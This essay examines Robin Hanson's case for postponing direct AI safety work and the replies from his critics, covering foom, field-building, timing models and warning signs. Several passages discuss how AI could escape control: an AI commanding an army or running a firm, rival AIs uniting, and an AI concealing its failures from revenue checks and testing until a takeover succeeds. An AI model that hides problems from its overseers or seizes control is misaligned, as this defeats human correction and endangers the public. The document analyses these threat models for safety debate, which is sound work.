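# Robin Hanson's "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?" and the case for postponing AI safety work

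## Hanson's argument for waiting

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI systems escape human control and do very large or irreversible harm. Since the 2000s a growing number of researchers have tried to reduce that danger ahead of time, mainly by working on alignment, making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Most of them have had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental tasks. The first of them had no such system to study, and critics asked whether the work could be much use before one existed.

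Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has pressed that question for longer than almost anyone. In the late 2000s he shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the few people writing about AI risk, and the two debated it there. Hanson set out his case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, posted on the same blog on 23 June 2022.

Hanson wants to postpone direct safety work, meaning research on the safety problem itself as opposed to saving money, training people or building a field. He does not want to postpone AI. When others called for a slowdown the following year, Hanson (2023) objected in *AI risk, again* that fearful regulation had kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years and could do the same to AI.

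### The premises

The 2022 post is an informal essay, and Hanson did not number its steps. In order, they run roughly as follows.

1. AI will probably spread the way energy and transport technologies did. Many suppliers will compete at similar prices, their systems will improve gradually and displace people task by task, and users will deal with most problems as they appear.
2. People help and harm one another mostly through roles such as employer, landlord, supplier, police officer and soldier. AIs that take over these roles will do their harm through them too, and competition will limit it as it does now. A worker can change employers, and every army has other armies to reckon with.
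3. Losing control of an AI resembles a coup, in which the managers of a firm or the commanders of an army stop answering to its owners or its government. Owners, law and liability insurance already handle that danger well enough.
4. People have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and nobody has such detail about powerful future AI. Money invested now will meanwhile grow and buy more analysis later.
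5. Very early effort would therefore make sense only if AI progress were unusually sudden.

Hanson calls this last quality lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. The extreme case is "foom", a local intelligence explosion in which one small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He grants that narrow technologies often advance in jumps. But jumps in many narrow areas average out across a broad one, and "mental tasks" is a broader category than energy or transport. An insight that improved ability across all mental tasks at once would have to be bigger than one that transformed either of those industries.

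He also had some evidence that automation was still an ordinary economic process. In 2022 he put AI's contribution to the economy at under 5%. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), published by the research group AI Impacts, he described his work with US automation ratings for some 800 job categories over 20 years. He found that greater automation of a job had almost no effect on its wages or the number of people doing it. These figures predate the wide use of large language models, so they support the claim about gradual spread only up to that point.

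Competition and the coup comparison concern how much harm AI would do, while the point about concrete detail concerns when research is useful. A reader could think AI far more dangerous than Hanson does and still agree that research should wait until there is something to examine. Hanson relies on this distinction himself. He could see why Yudkowsky, who expected foom, wanted early work, but he was puzzled by the many experts who no longer expected foom but still wanted early work.

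### From a taxi scheduler to an army

Hanson's example of lost control is an AI that a taxi firm uses for scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers or taking them where they want to go, the firm would quickly notice and replace it with another AI. The firm would not need a theory of AI control beforehand. The example works because the failure is visible in the service and the managers keep all the power they need to act on it.

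Neither condition is sure to hold when an AI has more authority. Hanson raises the harder cases of an AI that runs a whole firm and becomes unresponsive to its investors, and one that runs an army and becomes unresponsive to its government. The investors or the government could perhaps cut off some outside supplies, but he accepts that the AI might do substantial damage before it ran out of resources. The military case has a further difficulty, because a government ordinarily sends soldiers to remove a disobedient commander, and here the AI commands the soldiers.

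Hanson sees no reason to worry more about an AI seizing control of someone else's firm or army than about a group of people doing so. Managers and generals have staged coups against their superiors for as long as firms and armies have existed, and he thinks the safeguards societies have developed are usually enough. He also sees little externality, or cost to outsiders, because a rival's loss of control over its firm is mainly the rival's problem. But cars, planes and nuclear plants can hurt bystanders, so he would require their owners to show enough liability insurance to cover the losses.

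This is more convincing for firms than for armies. A firm whose managers go rogue mostly ruins its own investors, but an army out of control endangers people who had no say in how its government supervised it, and no insurer could compensate them for a lost war. Hanson acknowledged in 2017 that the usual methods sometimes fail, and gave wars and revolutions as examples. He claims that such failures remain survivable because each organisation is a small part of the world.

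### Cultural drift

Another worry is that today's world may be stable and worth having only because of a fragile mix of habits, institutions and values. AI might push that mix out of its safe range, or speed up a drift already under way. Hanson replies that people have voiced the same fear about immigration, letting the young question tradition, genetic engineering, social media and gay marriage. He thinks anyone moved by this fear should try to slow change in general rather than single out AI.

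Hanson does not claim that human descendants would keep present values. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said that every generation has lost control of the next, and that human values have already changed a great deal without machines. If nothing limits this change, values could drift arbitrarily far.

The reply shows that AI is not the only source of drift, but it doesn't show that AI is an ordinary one, and Hanson's own forecasts suggest it is not. In the 2023 post he expected a transition, most likely driven by AI, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Given that forecast, someone who fears rapid change in general could reasonably start with AI.

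### How the argument developed

The link between foom and early effort goes back to 2017. Hanson thought AI risk had by then become something of an industry, and he asked why society at large should worry about it so soon. He compared AI systems with organisations, which are more powerful than most individuals and which nobody controls by inspecting their motives. Other people can sue a rogue organisation, refuse to deal with it, punish it informally or shut it out of political coalitions. Hanson argued that whoever builds an organisation should think hard about keeping control of it, but outsiders can mostly leave that to the builder.

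Hanson described how foom would break this arrangement. A small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved system helps the team find several more, while other AI projects advance much less. Within hours to months, the system outdoes the entire rest of the world at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving its own abilities. Law, competition and politics restrain an organisation only while the others together are stronger than it is, so safety would then depend on somebody having got the system's initial design right. Someone who expects very smart machines, even soon, need not expect this scenario, which also requires that a single small team could pull away from everyone else. Hanson saw only one other main reason for society to be concerned at that stage, an ambition to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, and he doubted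 that this was worth attempting.

In March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson restated his position with a historical comparison. He argued that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the 20th century. Today's planners know about as little of future AI, he said, so they should save their resources or improve the control of existing ventures. He suggested decision markets, in which people bet on the consequences of a choice before anyone makes it. He also listed what foom requires. The project must keep its key innovation from its rivals and manage its own enormous internal coordination problems. The system must be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool, and its goals must diverge from those of its owners without their noticing in time.

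Liron Shapira replied within days in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), accepting that control is complicated and that present knowledge is inadequate, as it was in 1500. But Shapira argued that people in 1500 did not face something more intelligent than a hundred John von Neumanns thinking at a hundred times normal speed. They did not expect to die out if they failed to control it, and they did not expect it within a decade or two.

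The difference in timing damages Hanson's comparison most. The comparison is persuasive largely because four centuries separate the planner from the problem. A shorter gap gives a different answer, because a physicist in 1939 who wondered about the weapons of 1945 already knew about nuclear fission. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how far away the problem is, and Hanson seems to accept this. When his interviewers at AI Impacts raised the idea of building up a research field early, he answered that it would have been absurd to start a field of nuclear safety in the year 1000, and that one should build a field shortly before one needs it.

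### Whether firms are a fair comparison

Hanson has used the organisation analogy throughout. In an interview with the writer Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), he called any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts", one that can improve itself and does so slowly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also treats the record of corporations as a reason to doubt the standard argument for AI catastrophe.

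The usual objection is that organisations consist of people. One respondent to *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that states and corporations rely on humans and so have no incentive to get rid of them. They also contain competing factions that often fail to coordinate. An AGI might have neither limitation. *AI-enabled coups*, from the research group Forethought, makes a similar point about seizures of power. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, but advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to take over, but the point also weakens Hanson's comparison. A human coup can fail because soldiers refuse to take part. If AIs replace the soldiers,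 that check disappears unless somebody has designed a substitute.

A second objection appears in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where Shapira grants that a large firm is in some sense superintelligent but expects AI to be so much more capable that almost none of our experience with firms will apply.

Hanson answered this with economics. Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, and they have studied at length what agents gain by knowing things the principal cannot see. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson pointed out that this research has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses are still modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse as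 the candidates become more capable.

Tom Davidson and a co-author checked this claim in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out a catastrophic surprise. They did think enforcement was plausible while AIs are about as smart as people, because people would stop using AIs they could not hold to an agreement. They concluded that the literature provides little evidence for or against catastrophe, so it gives little support to either Hanson or his critics.

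His better answer is that any smart AI would have to compete with other AIs, and people would have AI advisers. He told Hanania that a genie that does terrible things to fulfil a careless wish is frightening because there is only one. If there were a million similar genies, each would have to avoid provoking the rest. In the comments under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he accused Shapira of assuming the conclusion. He argued that a single dominant AI exists only after foom, so its vast intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

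Another commenter replied that developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and nothing that would halt a training run when a model reached them. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate any sudden loss of customers. The commenter said that an AI that meant to take over was unlikely to let revenue fall before it had succeeded. In the example, the taxi scheduler fails openly because it has neither a reason nor the ability to hide.

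Rival AIs are a safeguard only if they do not unite against people. Yudkowsky expects that they would, which Hanson finds implausible. Some critics cite the European colonial powers, which fought each other constantly yet still divided much of the world between them. Hanson thinks AIs would start from a different position, because people will build them and each will begin inside human society, serving a particular owner. That is a fair reason to expect the early years to go well. It is less reassuring about a later period when AIs do most of the work and hold most positions of command, because their owners would then have little left to bargain with.

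Rejecting the analogy does not show that research must start early. At the end of *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that even if AI agents turned out to be unusually hard to control, that alone would not justify trying to solve the problem long before anyone knew the details.

### What Hanson concedes

Despite the title of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson does not mind groups exploring unlikely scenarios now, provided their relative budgets are proportionally small. In the Hanania interview, he put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at under 1%. He objected that too many of the few people who take the long-term future seriously had made foom their default picture of AI.

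Hanson was more specific with AI Impacts. He said the right amount of effort is "not zero at any time", because someone has to keep checking whether it is time to begin serious work, and only people who know the subject can do that well. He thought ten or a dozen people might be enough, and could imagine a hundred if the work also advanced related subjects such as decision theory. He thought it might be time to set up a tracking system that would show when serious work should begin, and he did not object to people working on problems already visible, such as hacking and deepfakes. He worried that with a larger movement, years of public alarm would lead people to ignore the warning when it mattered.

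The interviewers then described the research of Paul Christiano, who was looking for ways to align AI built with roughly the techniques of the day. Hanson had no objection to that strategy if such techniques would produce broad human-level AI within 20 years, but he did not think they would. In 2019 he estimated that reaching that level would take at least a century.

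## What effort is worth now and later

If dangerous AI is a century or more away, money saved now could grow a great deal first. At 3% a year above inflation, it would multiply about nineteenfold in a hundred years. A donor who could pay for one year of safety research today might therefore pay for many years of it later, and the later researchers would know more about what they were trying to control.

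### Savings and nearsightedness

That extra knowledge may be worth more than the interest. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers this question for existential risks generally, meaning threats of human extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more pressing, that policy would have done more good than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

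Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was guessing without data, but Hanson's interview with AI Impacts suggests why the figure could be so low. The designers of a nuclear plant go through the plans and ask what would happen if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. They need a particular design to do this, and Hanson said people almost never do it with a system they can describe only in the abstract.

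The relevance of early work is the value of a unit of research done now, as a fraction of its value if done once the real systems are known. If relevance is a tenth and savings double, a dollar saved does twenty times as much good as a dollar spent on direct work today. On these two considerations alone, waiting is always better, because early work can at best be fully relevant and savings normally grow. Justifying early effort requires another argument, either that certain kinds of labour grow faster than money or that the danger might arrive before anyone can spend the savings.

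### Labour that belongs early

Ord made the first of these arguments himself. Some labour, such as course setting and self-improvement, is worth more the sooner it happens. Course setting means finding out that a whole effort is heading the wrong way, for instance because it is training specialists in one risk when people with general skills would be more useful. Self-improvement covers education, better management and anything else that permanently increases what a person or organisation can do. A degree taken at 20 is useful for longer than one taken at 50.

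Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Investing money is the simplest case, but Ord thought recruiting people could do far better. An early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people most likely to be interested had joined. More cautiously, he thought work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early.

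Ord's last consideration is serial depth, the number of research steps that must be done one after another, however many people are working. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If making AI safe requires a long chain of discoveries, somebody has to start early enough to complete it. Ord was least sure about this consideration, and the examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

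He concluded that most direct work should come later, and that early effort should go into building up money, skills, influence and supporters, which people can use on whatever the problem turns out to be. He made exceptions for early research that helps later effort by showing whether a risk is credible, giving the subject academic standing or aiding recruitment, since a movement with nothing concrete to do would be hard to keep together.

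Ord also gave a rough timetable, with more attention to direction, capacity and growth "over the next decade" and more direct research in the decades after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Even on this timetable, the emphasis should have begun to shift towards direct work around 2024, and sooner for anyone who expected AGI before 2040.

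### When to build a field

Hanson accepts the half of this that favours waiting but not the half about growth, at least for AI so far. His interviewers at AI Impacts suggested that starting a field early could be useful because today's problems would share some parts with later ones. Hanson answered with his comparison to nuclear safety in the year 1000, and said the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until somebody needs it. He called it crazy to be out by a factor of ten or a thousand.

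This rule is easier to reconcile with Ord's advice than the medieval example suggests, because Hanson and Ord disagree mostly about when AGI will arrive. A field that grows by 25% a year takes about ten years to become ten times as large, and its first recruits need years of training before that. If AGI is 25 years away, as Ord's survey implied at the low end, Hanson's rule allows building the field fairly soon. If AGI is a century or more away, a field founded now would have nothing concrete to study for most of that time.

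Ord and Hanson may also disagree about what growth does to a movement. Ord warned that recruiting too fast could lower a movement's quality, change its values or make it more likely to collapse. Hanson worries about the effect on the audience. He contrasted AI risk with computer security, where experts can give measured warnings because no crowd of enthusiasts is shouting alongside them.

### Hedging against an early arrival

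The other argument for acting early starts from uncertainty about when the danger will come. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if it comes soon, few people will have worked on it by then, whereas if it comes late, many more will have worked on it for decades, in a richer world. An additional researcher makes a bigger difference when few others have worked on the problem, and only people working today can do anything about the early case.

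Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model of this that compares a little extra work on two problems. In problem S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in problem L, it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The value of extra work on either problem is the probability of facing it, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra work is what solves it.

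To estimate that chance, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a few factors of ten. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In other words, success rises with the logarithm of total effort, and one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total. If n is the relevance of work done now and r is all the relevant work a problem will ever receive, the comparison is

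v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, work on the early problem was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures gives extra work on the early problem about three times the value of extra work on the late one.

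He then built a second model in which work attracts more work. Anyone who raises the cumulative effort on a problem by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on, so the effect of new work depends on how much has already been done. By the median estimate, the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one, so a 1% increase takes less work on the early problem. That advantage is too small to make up for early AI being less likely. The ratio of the value of early work to late work becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late problem worth about 1.5 times as much. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

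The inputs were very uncertain. The first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with everyone's lowest answers and about 150 with everyone's highest. Both models also compare two kinds of work that people could do now, so neither directly applies to Hanson's choice between working and saving. Still, the models include a consideration missing from Ord's original account. Ord later added a paragraph that credited Cotton-Barratt with a major additional reason for early direct work and said the effect could be large.

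Hedging has a drawback too, because some preparation for a late arrival also has to start early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time and would matter more if AGI came later. But work aimed at an early arrival also produces researchers who can move to other problems if AGI comes later.

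### A worked example

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns also lets us compare working and saving. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger comes early, after 100 units of labour in total, and a 90% chance that it comes late, after 10,000 units. A unit of work adds value equal to 1 divided by the total number of units.

A fully relevant unit of work done now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.1/100 + 0.9/10,000, or 0.00109. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the early case. A unit saved at 5% a year for 20 years grows to 2.65 units. If the early danger arrives before anyone can spend the savings, they help only in the late case, and their expected value is 2.65 × 0.9/10,000, or about 0.00024. Working now is therefore better than saving if the work is more than about 22% relevant (0.00024/0.00109).

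Ord's guess of under a tenth is well below that threshold. But if the chance of early danger is 50% instead of 10%, the threshold drops to about 3%. Work with a relevance of exactly a tenth is better than saving once the chance of early danger passes roughly 20%.

If a warning always comes in time to spend the savings in the early case as well, the savings are worth 0.1/100 + 0.00024, or 0.00124, even if they have earned nothing by then. That is more than the value of fully relevant work today, so waiting is better however relevant early work is. The table adds an intermediate case, in which a usable warning comes half the time.

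| Chance of early danger | Chance of usable warning | Work now wins if relevance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% |
| 10% | 100% | never |
| 50% | 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 50% | 100% | never |

The answer therefore depends mainly on how likely a usable warning is. With even odds of one, raising the chance of early danger from 10% to 50% lowers the threshold only from 68% to 52%. However, the example favors saving by assuming that money can buy good research immediately and at full value once the warning comes.

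### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The funder aims to maximize the chance of success, averaged over the possible dates for AGI.

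Spending on research and spending on influence both have sharply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget yields only 1.23 times as much new research. Existing research loses 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated, and influence loses about a quarter. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. These numbers are Cook's guesses, and Cook admitted to spending as little as five minutes on some of them.

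The table gives the approximate best rate of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a yearly share of the funder's money. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

By their estimate, actual spending was at most 3%. Greater difficulty raises the best spending rate when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, since a funder with decades left can save until it has enough to reach the steep part. Cook later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and found that the best constant rate was 4% to 6%, still above actual spending.

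These numbers count against Hanson less than they seem. About half the money goes to influence, and the "research" half includes training researchers, which Ord also wanted early. Cook and Corlouer built a second version that separates things that grow, such as skills and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. Its funder puts at most about 3% a year into direct work with a median date of 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% with a median of 2030. An independent model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also produced a best rate of no more than 5% a year, even with AGI expected early.

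The main model leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which its creators considered its biggest weakness. It also leaves out the help that safety researchers might get from AI. The steady returns it assumes look optimistic in hindsight. Cook's estimate of the wealth available to effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the money for AI safety, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out.

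### From money to researchers

Anyone who saves money to spend on AI safety later will also have to find people to hire. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, raised this with Hanson in 2019 in the comments on Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which listed reasons to hurry that did not depend on foom.

Dai asked whom the advice to wait was meant for. Researchers who stop working on alignment now do not increase the number of researchers later. Donors can save, but Dai expected plenty of funding once the warning signs were clearer. Talent was already scarcer than money, and it would still be scarcer when donors spent their savings. If money could do little for alignment today, Dai thought a donor might do better to give it to another cause now than to save it for alignment later.

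Hanson replied that there is nothing to debate unless somebody can move something, whether one calls it resources or talent. That is fair, but it leaves open how much research the saved money will buy. In the worked example, if the difficulty of hiring cancels all the returns on the savings, the 22% threshold falls to about 8%, which is below Ord's 10%. A donor who accepts Dai's point could also save by training people now who can work on whatever problem appears.

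### Total resources or elapsed time

One reply in the same thread held that waiting can make sense even if AI changes fast, so long as there is enough warning and people can move resources to the problem quickly. Hanson was confident about the second condition, arguing that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, not the time. He granted that some problems take time regardless of resources, but this did not seem to be one of them.

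Several commenters disagreed. One observed that scientific fields given a thousand times the resources had not advanced a thousand times as fast. This might be because the easy discoveries came first, because a few exceptional people do most of the important work, or because large fields struggle to find and use their own best results. Another compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. A third believed this was the usual view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group Yudkowsky co-founded.

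Another commenter offered a rule of thumb from software, that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, it would take ten billion programmers to do in two years what ten can do in twenty. The rule shouldn't be taken literally, but if it is even partly right, a late rush would be very inefficient. The commenter saw an exception if safety needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption. Many independent teams could then each try, and the chance of success would rise roughly with their number.

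Cook and Corlouer also assumed that a late rush of spending would add little research. Their model has an optional "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend some of its remaining money. They guessed that only a few researchers, perhaps inside the leading laboratory, would then have the access to do useful work, so doubling the research budget would add only 3% or 4% to the research done. A six-month alarm, with a tenth of the remaining money available to spend, still raised the expected chance of success by 36%. Surprisingly, it also made it worthwhile to spend faster before the alarm.

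Much of this disagreement is about what safety research consists of. Dai thought the safest approaches required solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century, so starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected the useful work to be on concrete variations of real systems. If he is right about the work, a late start does much less harm, because many teams can test and repair such systems at the same time.

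## Whether warning would come in time

In the worked example, a certain and usable warning always made waiting the better choice. Hanson expects a warning because he expects AI progress to be smooth. When he explained this reasoning to AI Impacts, he supposed that human-level AI is, on average, 200 years away.

If advanced AI will come from a single discovery that somebody could make at any time, the chance of that discovery is 0.5% each year, or nearly 10% over 20 years. The year before it would look like any other. Hanson accepted that odds like these would be a reason to start safety work now.

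If AGI requires a great many small advances, lucky and unlucky years would largely cancel out, and the wait might be only 10% shorter or longer than expected. If the expected wait is 200 years, AGI would then arrive about 180 to 220 years from now, with almost no chance of arriving in the next 20 years.

This is reassuring only if somebody knows roughly how far there is to go. Hanson thought that people who had spent decades in AI did know, because they had met enough hard problems to see that they were not close. In his view, a field that has taken decades to get halfway will not finish in five years. He granted that if nobody knew how much work remained, the date of arrival would again look fairly random. His confidence depends on two claims, that progress is smooth and that AGI is far away, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

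### Citations, locomotives and past booms

Hanson's most concrete measure of lumpiness is how often researchers cite each paper. The few most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field. He sees a similar pattern in industrial innovation, and recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 in which the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

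Hanson also pointed to earlier waves of excitement about automation, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people saw a machine do something new and concluded that machines would soon do the rest. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a real lump of progress, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that foom needs an advance that is very lumpy, improves abilities broadly, and stays secret within one project for a long time. He said each of these is rare. One reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress. If so, multiplying their separate probabilities makes foom look less likely than it is.

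In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the citation evidence. He thinks the usual citation pattern shows only that many people in a field work on different problems. Citations in mathematics follow that pattern too, yet the Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, so the progress looks gradual in hindsight, but at the time nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained.

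That seems right about citations, but it weakens Hanson's broader point less, because a proof settles one question, whereas AGI has to be good at nearly everything. Byrnes put the choice well when he asked whether AGI would arrive like the Wright brothers' aeroplane or like the operating system Linux, which slowly and publicly went from almost useless to very useful.

### Jumps in past technologies

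AI Impacts looked for better evidence in the history of technology. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances and found historical data on 38 related trends. They projected each trend forward at its past rate and measured how many years early a new record came. For example, if a technology had been improving by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

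They found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead of its past rate of progress. Ten of these were clear jumps of more than a century.

| Development | What the researchers measured | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of delivering a military payload | 351 years |
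| A new class of superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 years |

Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress, and such jumps made up 14% of all progress on average. But the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Jumps were also much more frequent in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. These findings fit Hanson's view that most progress comes in small steps and that narrow measures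 jump more often. Neither of the two AI trends had a large jump, but that is a very small sample.

The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a clear century-sized jump, or about 2% over 20 years. That is well below the 10% in Hanson's single-discovery case, but it is not negligible, since one such jump would be enough to bring forward something people expected in a hundred years.

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden result. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. Once they could fly far enough to cross it, they broke the record by a factor of about four. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks that anyone following the speed of rockets could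 have predicted it.

Byrnes describes how this might happen with AI. The world already contains books, software, spare computers and people who can be hired or deceived. One version of an AI might gain little from these, while a slightly better version could use them all. People might see this coming if they tracked the right ability, but probably not if they tracked the AI's overall usefulness.

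Grace also noticed that progress tends to be faster after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump, though she had checked this only quickly. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a poor time to start preparing, because more fast progress would probably follow.

### How long a transition would last

Hanson also expects time to respond because past changes in the growth rate of the world economy suggest to him that the next transition will last about a decade. He thinks that leaves plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal any alignment problems.

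In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira asked what justified extrapolating from past growth rates. Someone who wanted to know whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity would work out what the explosion does, rather than object that economic change has never happened within minutes. Shapira thinks people should likewise reason about AI from how it works, and that past growth rates are relevant only once that reasoning has shown AI to be an ordinary economic event.

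Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered no other way to estimate the speed. He added that appealing to uncertainty could not support a scenario that needed several unlikely assumptions at once. Shapira replied that there must be fairly simple designs for an AI that can plan its way to almost any goal, and saw no reason why reaching the first one should take long.

Neither Hanson nor Shapira has much evidence about timing. Hanson is extrapolating from a handful of transitions in human history, and Shapira's argument, even if correct, shows that such an AI is possible but not how quickly anyone will build it. Another commenter made the more practical objection that a decade of testing might not be long enough to find a problem that an AI was trying to hide. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software used by much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years, and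 a comparable flaw called Log4Shell lasted about seven, even though both were accidental mistakes in code that anyone could read.

### Who would sound the alarm

Even visible signs are of little use if people disagree about what they mean. A fire alarm works partly because everyone who hears it knows at once that it is acceptable to leave the building. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI*, that there will be no comparable signal that AGI is near. Byrnes cites the essay's examples of how badly people have predicted when a technology will or won't arrive. He thinks this record counts against confident claims that AGI is far off as much as claims that it is close.

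Yudkowsky asked Hanson what would change his mind "short of the world actually ending". In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson said that unusually lumpy citations in recent AI research would, and he had earlier suggested two big lumps in a row. He told AI Impacts that he would also be moved by evidence that a better overall design can make a system 10 or 100 times as capable, rather than 10% better. He suggested tracking how close AGI is by asking experts which parts of various hard problems machines can and cannot yet handle.

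Hanson has also proposed economic warning signs. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he observed that far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. He wrote that the time to worry about AI displacing people is when AI's share of income gets high.

These are real tests, which many forecasters never supply. But the economic tests could give a late warning, because businesses take time to adopt what a laboratory can already do. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant university graduate, who might need from six months to 20 years to become as competent as senior staff, depending on the job. Over that period AI's share of income could stay small while the systems were already hard to control. Expert judgements about particular problems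 would give an earlier sign, though people would have to agree in advance on what result should trigger action. In the 2019 discussion under Wei Dai's post, one commenter summed up the case against foom as expecting that people in the industry would notice problems in time. Another pointed out that some people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed problems, and asked why that didn't count.

### Danger without a jump

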